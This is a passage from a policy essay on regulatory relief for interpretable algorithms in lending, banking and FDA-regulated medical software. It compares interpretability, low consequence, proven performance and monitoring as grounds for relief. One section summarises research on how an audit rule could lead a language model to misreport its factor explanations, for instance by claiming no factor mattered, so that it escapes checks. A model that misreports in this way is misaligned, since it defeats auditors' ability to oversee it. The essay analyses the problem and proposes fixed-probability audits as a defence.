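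The simple scores in this comparison were weak alternatives, however. A linear model with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, so most of the simple scores' extra error came from dropping variables. A model based only on a commercial credit score also beat the five-variable scores, with an error of 0.1031. Nobody could follow 518 weights, but an additive model with 20 or 30 curves might have come much closer to the complex score. The ranking held when Blattner and colleagues allowed ten or twenty variables, but these models were still linear. Their evidence is good against a strict limit on complexity but weaker against a preference for the best readable model available.

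The regulator in their model also has unusual powers. She knows the data as well as the lender does and can dictate some of the score's behaviour. In the United States, she would need a law giving her authority to act on the approval gap, now that the CFPB has removed the effects test from Regulation B.

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) uses a different model, in which two companies compete on price, quality and explanations. Requiring some explanation often makes society better off, but requiring full explanations can leave both companies and customers worse off. If companies can choose whether to offer explanations, they can serve customers with different tastes and avoid price wars. But explanations in this model are a feature that customers enjoy, like faster service, and they expose no dangerous defects.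 The result is therefore a reason for caution about how much companies must explain to customers, and has little bearing on what they should show a safety regulator.

### When to make the rule and when to check it

Regulators can also choose which stage a rule governs and when to check compliance. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) treats these as separate decisions. A rule can govern a developer's choices before training, such as which inputs or types of model to use. It can also govern the trained model before anyone uses it, or the results once people do. A regulator can check compliance with a rule about the trained model before launch, or only if something goes wrong.

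They illustrate the choice with a lender that can use either a risky lending rule or a conservative one. Three-quarters of the time, the data available during training show that the economy will probably be healthy, and both the lender and the regulator prefer the risky rule. The rest of the time, the data show that a slump is certain, and the regulator wants the conservative rule while the lender still prefers the risky one. Examining the model and its training data costs c.

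| What the regulator does | Regulator's benefit | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Bans the risky rule before training | 2 | 2.5 |
| Punishes bad results heavily | 2 | 2.5 |
| Examines every model before use | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
| Examines the model only if the risky rule meets a slump | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |

A ban is too rigid because it prevents the lender from lending freely even when that would be sensible. Heavy punishment for bad results makes the lender avoid the risky rule even when the data look good, because a sensible choice can still turn out badly. Examining the model lets the regulator judge whether the lender chose reasonably given what it knew. If she examines the model only after a bad result, she has to do so a quarter of the time, and the threat of examination is enough to make the lender choose well.

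The example depends partly on its numbers. If the penalty only took away the lender's profit, the lender would choose exactly as the regulator wished, and the regulator would never need to examine anything. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that a mild penalty could fail if the lender still had some hope of a healthy economy after seeing bad signs.

A readable model should cost less to examine, so interpretability lowers c in this example. Suppose c is 1 for an opaque model and 0.4 for a readable one. Examining every opaque model before use would leave the regulator with 1.75, less than if she did nothing. Examining every readable model would leave her with 2.35, so it would be worth doing. As in Lambin and Raizonville's model, cheaper scrutiny gives the regulator a reason to do more of it.

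But she does better still if she waits for a bad result, which would give her 2.65 for the readable model. Relief could work this way too, with the developer of a readable model lodging the model and its training records with the regulator before launch, and the regulator examining them only after a bad result. This saves time and preserves the evidence, but it works only if the regulator hears about bad results and the threat of a later examination deters the developer. A lender's losses in a slump are easy to see, but the makers of excluded clinical software don't have to file injury reports, so the regulator might never learn that it should examine their models. Even if it did, the examination would come too late for a patient who had already died.

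Gillis and colleagues see a role for rules that apply before training when later checks would be very expensive, or when the regulator simply wants developers not to use a particular input. They also mention stress tests, in which the regulator runs a trained model on cases she chooses. These tests require no explanation from the developer and work the same way for a points score and a neural network.

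### Showing only the readable part

A developer could split a system in two and show the regulator only the part that people can read. Suppose a lender replaces a neural network with a five-item points card, but one item is a "behaviour score" from another neural network with 500 inputs. A loan officer can add up the points without knowing why the applicant received so few for behaviour.

A readable model can contain opaque parts even when its developer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The data for FICO's 2018 competition included an outside estimate of each applicant's risk, so even a short, clear model could depend on a number calculated elsewhere. If regulators granted relief to a scorecard without checking its inputs, developers would have an incentive to move the complexity into those inputs.

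A regulator can counter splitting by defining the system as everything between the original records and the decision, and granting relief only if every component qualifies. It could also set the behaviour score to its average for every applicant and count how many decisions change. If 30 percent change, the card does not fully explain how the lender decides. Splitting is less of a problem when another rule already covers the opaque part, such as when a regulated device measures a spot on a scan and separate software applies a guideline to the measurement.

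### Attaching a pleasing explanation

Developers of opaque models could instead seek relief by offering a favorable post-hoc explanation. They could rig the model to produce one, as Slack and colleagues did, or choose whichever of several explanation methods gives the most favorable result.

The way a regulator checks explanations can make this worse. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a rule under which a language model reports how much each factor affected its decision, and an auditor is more likely to check the factors with higher reported importance. Suppose the auditor can check one factor, and the report gives postcode an importance of 0.6, experience 0.2 and everything else zero. The auditor checks postcode with a probability of 0.6 / 0.8, or 75 percent. If the report gave postcode only 0.1, the probability would fall to 33 percent. If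 it listed nothing, the rule would trigger no check, so a model that follows its incentives reports that no factor mattered. Rewarding the model for each factor it reports creates the opposite incentive, to list factors that had no effect.

This is a smaller version of the problem with auditing the explainable company more. An auditor can reduce it by checking each factor with a fixed probability, whatever the report contains. The developer would also have to name its explanation method in advance, so that it couldn't pick a convenient one later.

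### Choosing a weaker model to avoid review

Some developers might build a genuinely readable model that is worse for users. Suppose a company could avoid a $2 million review by choosing a readable model over a more accurate opaque one. The opaque model would earn the company $1.5 million more before the cost of review and prevent $10 million more in harm to patients. The company would make $500,000 more by choosing the readable model, while patients would bear the $10 million in harm. The company could do this without lying, and the regulator may never learn that a better model was possible.

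US rules on medical software already create an incentive of this kind. The developer of the cardiovascular risk tool in the FDA's example can avoid review by leaving out genetic variants of unproven relevance, even if they would improve the predictions. This may be right when the evidence for the variants is poor, but it also discourages the developer from finding out whether they are relevant.

Simple models can be costly for companies too, which limits how many will choose them to avoid review. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Walter Zhang describes research on what companies would lose if they could target customers only with simple rules, such as a discount for everyone in Philadelphia. But while a company that predicts badly in marketing loses its own profits, a hospital's software supplier may lose very little when its tool misses a diagnosis, so it has less reason to pay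 for accuracy.

A regulator could require any developer who claims relief to train an opaque model on the same data and report the difference in accuracy. The interpretable model would qualify only if the gap stayed below a limit set in advance. Training the second model would use up some of the saving from relief. If the developer trained it carelessly, the gap could look smaller than it should, so the regulator would need to repeat the comparison for a sample of applicants.

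Regulators can also look for models that only just qualify. If relief covers scores with up to ten inputs and a third of new scores have exactly ten, developers are probably designing to the limit. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates markets of 80 companies over 240 periods under different regulatory designs. In one, the regulator changes the threshold and the audit rate when harm rises or companies cluster near the boundary. Another adds random variation to the audit margins and a check on actual harm, without increasing the expected number of audits.

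A regulator can follow the advice to promise relief in advance and still audit at random. It could announce that it will audit 8 percent of qualifying models each year, but keep secret which models it will choose and which cases it will test them on. Developers could then count on lighter treatment without being able to prepare for the audit.

### Claiming relief while keeping the model secret

A developer may also want credit for a readable model that it refuses to show anyone. According to *Access Denied* (2025), companies lobby to limit auditors' access, justify secrecy by citing intellectual property or the risk that people will game the system, and put outside auditors at risk of legal retaliation. Public bodies also rarely share information about the algorithms they use, despite freedom of information laws.

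Some worries about disclosure are genuine, since a published fraud score could help fraudsters. But *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that they justify much less secrecy than people assume. Companies can usually disclose the characteristics of their training data and their main design choices without helping anyone game the system or harming innovation, even if the algorithm itself is inscrutable. The paper proposes legal presumptions about which kinds of secrecy are unacceptable and who must prove what in a dispute.

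A developer could also keep a model secret from the public while disclosing it to an auditor. *Access Denied* quotes a proposal from UK regulators for a secure third-party sandbox where owners could share algorithms and outside experts could analyse them. A lender that asks for relief because its score is readable could reasonably keep the score off its website, but it would have to let the regulator's reviewers read all of it.

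## Other grounds for relief: low consequence, proven performance and monitoring

Regulators can lighten a developer's duties without anyone interpreting its model. Bank supervisors do this when little depends on a model's output. Under other rules, developers can earn lighter duties through a good statistical record or a commitment to keep checking a system after launch. If regulators can already use these grounds to identify the systems that deserve lighter treatment, interpretability may add little.

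### The statistical test in Regulation B

US lenders generally may not count an applicant's age against her. Regulation B makes an exception for a scoring system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The definition, which Lexaris reproduces, starts from any system that evaluates applicants mechanically, using key facts about the applicant and the transaction. To qualify, a system must meet four conditions:

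- It rests on data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- Its purpose is to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, such as reducing bad debts.
- Its developer built and validated it using accepted statistical methods.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions get worse.

The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) adopted the Federal Reserve's version of the regulation with almost no substantive changes, and the CFPB's April 2026 amendments kept this definition.

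According to BankersOnline's *Credit Scoring Systems Under Reg B*, the definition is used only to decide whether a system may consider age. A lender can still use a system that doesn't meet the definition, but the regulation treats that system as judgmental. The lender may then consider age only to assess something relevant to repayment, such as whether an applicant close to retirement will have enough income until the loan ends. Validation doesn't allow a system to consider other protected traits. The Federal Reserve (2010) told Congress that a scoring system may not consider race, religion, national origin or sex.

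Even where Regulation B lets lenders use age, it limits how they use it. Suppose a lender's records support 10 points for applicants under 30, 20 points from 30 to 44, 35 points from 45 to 61, and 25 points for anyone older. Regulation B classes people aged 62 or over as elderly, and the lender may not treat them worse than the younger group it favours most, so it must give them 35 points. If its records supported 40 points for these older applicants, it would have to give them 40.

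None of the four conditions concerns readability. A neural network with 500 inputs could qualify, but a six-item card that an experienced loan officer wrote from memory could not, even if her colleagues could easily follow it. Congress and the regulators were worried about a sensitive input here, and they asked for repayment records instead of an explanation.

Revalidation can miss mistakes because a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If a flawed score leads it to refuse most carpenters, it will collect few records of carpenters repaying, and revalidation may never reveal the mistake. Someone who can read how the score works could see that carpenters lose points and ask why. To find out whether they should, the lender would still have to lend to some carpenters or find data from another lender that had.

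### The no-action letter to Upstart

In September 2017, the CFPB issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, an online lending company. Upstart's machine-learning model used data such as education and employment history as well as ordinary credit data. CFPB staff wrote that they had no present intention of recommending supervisory or enforcement action over the model under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter didn't change the law, bind courts or other regulators, or endorse the model.

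In return, Upstart agreed to report regularly on its lending and compliance. It compared its model with one that used traditional credit data and no machine learning, to find out whether more people got credit under its model and whether gaps by race, ethnicity, sex or age were larger. If a gap was larger, Upstart had to check whether people in different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate, which nobody could determine by reading the model.

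According to results the CFPB published in August 2019, Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, and average interest rates on approved loans were 16 percent lower. It approved people with credit scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often. Upstart found no gaps for minority, female or older applicants that required further analysis under its testing plan.

These were Upstart's own figures, and comparison with a weak traditional model would have made the gains look larger. A gap that is no larger than before can still be large. The law firm Relman Colfax, which monitored Upstart's lending under a separate agreement with two advocacy groups, reported in 2021 that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones.

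The CFPB gave Upstart a new three-year letter in November 2020 but ended it in June 2022 at the company's request. Upstart wanted to add a significant number of new variables to its model without waiting for the CFPB to review them. Because the relief covered a particular model, Upstart had to give it up to make the change quickly. A readable model would have let the CFPB see immediately what each new variable did, which might have shortened the wait. But the CFPB would still have needed new tests to learn how the changes affected approvals and defaults.

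### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper states that it is neither guidance nor a proposed policy, and that it doesn't settle whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

The paper sorts software functions by how independently they act and how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: giving information without pointing to a particular action, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. Potential harm ranges from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports several of the FDA's examples.

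| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Directs a patient towards an action | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises how to adjust a dose of basal insulin |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA would look at what the software does in practice. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive, and a chatbot that starts with general information can become directive as the conversation goes on. Sending everyone to the emergency department would also count as a failure.

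Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing risk classes for devices. A developer can therefore tell from the grid that its insulin tool is riskier than a rash tool, but not how many more patients it would have to test.

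### Exams for software

The FDA suggests evaluating these devices somewhat as doctors are evaluated. The first step would be benchmarking, which uses standard tests run without patients. It has ten elements covering safety, clinical skill and performance under varied conditions, plus one for agents that carry out several steps by themselves. One element tests whether the device recognises an emergency in time, and another whether it expresses false confidence when the evidence is disputed. The tests would apply to the finished product. The law firm WSGR explains that a language model's own benchmark results would probably not be enough, because prompts, retrieved documents and the user interface can change how the product performs.

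Clinical confirmation would follow, because a device can pass an exam and still do badly in a busy clinic. The developer might run the device on old patient records, or alongside real care with its outputs hidden from staff. It could also use actors as patients, ask clinicians to judge the outputs on real cases, or conduct a prospective study, though the FDA doesn't think every device would need one. The FDA also asks whether the test should sometimes measure the clinician and the AI working together, to catch automation bias that a test of the software alone would miss.

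None of the ten elements concerns whether anyone can explain how the model reached its output. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* reports that the FDA cites two studies that describe generative AI as "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device rules and propose testing competence instead. Opacity is therefore a reason for these exams, and developers do not have to eliminate it first.

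The user's ability to check the output does matter. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to judge an answer. The FDA also notes that this seems consistent with the independent review criterion for excluded clinical software. So a tool that gives a specialist checkable evidence might count as less risky than the same tool used by a patient. That could reduce the evidence the developer needs, but the paper doesn't propose dropping the exams.

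The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer of a language model describes its architecture, training data and known failures. Device makers could refer to this file in their applications. Reviewers would learn more about the model, but the file would not make its internal workings interpretable.

### More checking after sale, less before

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the developer monitors it more closely after sale. Monitoring could mean repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after each major change, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, or watching for signs of declining performance.

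Innolitics strongly supports the trade and has a commercial interest in it, because the company helps others bring such devices to market. It argues that a trial before launch tests one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the model and the patients change. This argument is stronger for generative AI because a device maker's supplier may update the underlying language model without much notice.

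But monitoring finds faults only after people have started using the device. Suppose a device gives seriously harmful advice once in every 2,000 uses. A test on 300 cases before launch would miss the problem 86 percent of the time. After launch, doctors use the device 10,000 times a month and reviewers check 200 of those uses. Even if the reviewers recognise every error they see, they will take more than ten months on average to find the first one, and by then about 50 patients will have received harmful advice. If they check 2,000 uses a month, the average falls to about seven weeks and eight patients.

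Reviewers have to check about 6,000 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such an error, whether they do it before or after launch. Launching first lets the developer earn money and patients who could benefit get the device sooner, but other patients bear the risk during the review. This may be a fair trade for advice on rashes, but it would be hard to defend for stroke treatment without a large test first. The hidden trial alongside real care would let reviewers check many of those cases without exposing anyone to the device's advice.

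Lenz notes that FDA guidance already allows data collected after a device goes on sale to settle some remaining questions about it, but says that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this approach.

### What people told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments offering a wide variety of advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) lists patients, health care providers and device companies among the commenters.

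The U.S. Chamber of Commerce likes the two axes but worries about sharp lines between categories. If a small change in a product's description greatly increases the burden, developers may design around the line instead of reducing the risk. The Chamber wants requirements to rise gradually, and it wants clear criteria with worked examples for placing a device on the grid. It also objects to treating every tool for patients as riskier, because a tool that prepares a patient for her next appointment is very different from one that tells her to change her medication today.

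These points are sensible, but they are in tension. Clear criteria help developers see where they stand, but also make it easier to aim just below a boundary. The FDA could reduce this problem by asking for only a little more evidence at each step up the scale, so that developers would gain little by doing so.

Vaidya reported that some provider groups want developers, not doctors, held responsible. Hospitals that answered an earlier FDA request had taken a similar position. MedTech Dive reported that they considered monitoring the manufacturers' job, and that many hospitals lack the resources to evaluate or monitor these tools. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggested requirements for manufacturers ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance, depending on how the FDA classifies the device.

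Providers have an obvious interest in passing the work and the blame to someone else. They also have a good argument, because one manufacturer can compare results from hundreds of hospitals and spot an error that each hospital sees only once. But the manufacturer needs the hospitals' help to do this, since they hold the records of what happened to the patients. This arrangement would be very different from the exclusion for clinical software, which relies on each doctor to check the advice she receives.

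### Safeguards in place of an explanation

Banks face the same problem with models that predict well but are difficult to explain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, proposes a way to allow some of these models. It starts from a position close to Rudin's. For critical decisions, supervisors could require models that people can understand directly, or at least sufficiently informative explanation methods for opaque ones. A developer that chose a complex model would have to show how much better it performed than a simpler one across varied scenarios.

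They would then go further and let banks and insurers use a model that falls short of the standard for explanations if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". The shortfall would have to be limited, and supervisors would consider how risky the use was. The firm would also need safeguards to make up for the missing explanation. These might include:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results
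- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stricter control of data and more human oversight
- a circuit breaker that stops the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions

For uses that could seriously hurt customers or the firm itself, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

Most of these safeguards work whether or not anyone understands the model. A lender could set a circuit breaker that stops automatic approvals if the share of applicants approved moves by five percentage points in a day. Human oversight is a less convincing substitute for understanding the model. An employee who can't tell why a model refused someone has little basis for deciding whether to overrule it, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that she will often agree with it.

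Other authorities are stricter. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that under the guidelines of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, a firm may consider an outside supplier's model fit for purpose only if the firm fully understands the model. Many uses of commercial language models would fail that test.

Regulatory capital, the money a bank must have available to absorb losses, needs more caution. A bank that uses its own model to calculate this amount benefits directly when the model underestimates risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for some kinds of risk, or combining them with a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement.

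Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard rules but $60 billion under its own model. Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, sets a floor of 72.5 percent of the standard figure, so the bank must base its capital on at least $72.5 billion. If supervisors set a floor of 85 percent for opaque models, the figure would be $85 billion. At a minimum ratio of 8 percent, the bank would need $6.8 billion in capital instead of $5.8 billion. The stricter floor limits the damage from a model that understates risk, even if supervisors never find the flaw. It also reduces the bank's reward for using a better model.

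One problem with the waiver is that loans take years to go bad. A model can look significantly better through five good years and then fail in the first recession. Stress tests can simulate only the recessions that somebody has imagined. An interpretable model might help, because an economist could see that it scores borrowers higher when house prices are rising and ask what happens when prices fall.

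### The grounds compared

A regulator choosing among these grounds needs to know whether it can verify each one, whether each one tracks harm, and how a developer might game it.

| Ground for relief | Can a regulator verify it? | Does it track harm? | How could a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Easily for a short points score, with much more work for a post-hoc explanation | Only through the defects that readers find | Hide complexity in an input, or choose a flattering explanation |
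| Low consequence | Partly, from the intended use and how people actually use the system | Directly, but it doesn't show how often errors happen | Describe a narrower use than customers will make of it |
| Proven performance | Yes, by repeating the tests on new cases | Closely, if the tests measure outcomes that matter | Pick easy cases or a weak comparison |
| Monitoring | Yes, once the system is in use | Closely, but only after some people may have suffered harm | Review too few cases, or overlook the bad ones |

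A regulator can use the severity of the harm a system could cause to decide how much evidence to require. Interpretability, proven performance and monitoring are alternative ways of supplying that evidence. Being interpretable therefore doesn't entitle a model that could kill someone to the same treatment as a harmless one.

Consequence can be hard to judge, because a small risk to each user can still harm many people. Suppose five million people use a tool that suggests creams for rashes, and one in 100,000 of them has a skin cancer that the tool mistakes for poison ivy. The typical error would waste a tube of cream, but 50 people would lose time they needed for treatment. A regulator has to consider rare errors and the number of users as well as the typical error.

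Performance is the easiest ground to verify independently, but developers can train their models on the test data. Innolitics reports that the FDA warns in its paper that public benchmarks may leak into a model's training data. According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether qualified third parties could keep test data secret. Secret tests are a good defence against gaming and work for every kind of model.

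The two better-established privileges also depend on good results. Regulation B lets a lender use age because its scoring system has passed a statistical test, and the Financial Stability Institute paper would excuse a bank from explaining a model because the model performs better. Neither excuses a developer from demonstrating results because people can read its model, which is what premise 4 of the safety argument would require.

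Interpretability can still strengthen the other grounds for relief. Suppose monitoring shows that a sepsis score has started missing five more patients a day because a laboratory now reports one result in different units. If the score is a short formula, staff might find the cause in a day. If it is a neural network, they might need two weeks, and 65 more patients could be missed in the extra 13 days. A hospital that switched the tool off at the first alarm would avoid those misses, but it would go without the tool for longer if the tool were a neural network. A regulator could measure this advantage by planting faults and timing the repairs, then give developers some credit for faster repairs when deciding how much uncertainty to accept before launch.
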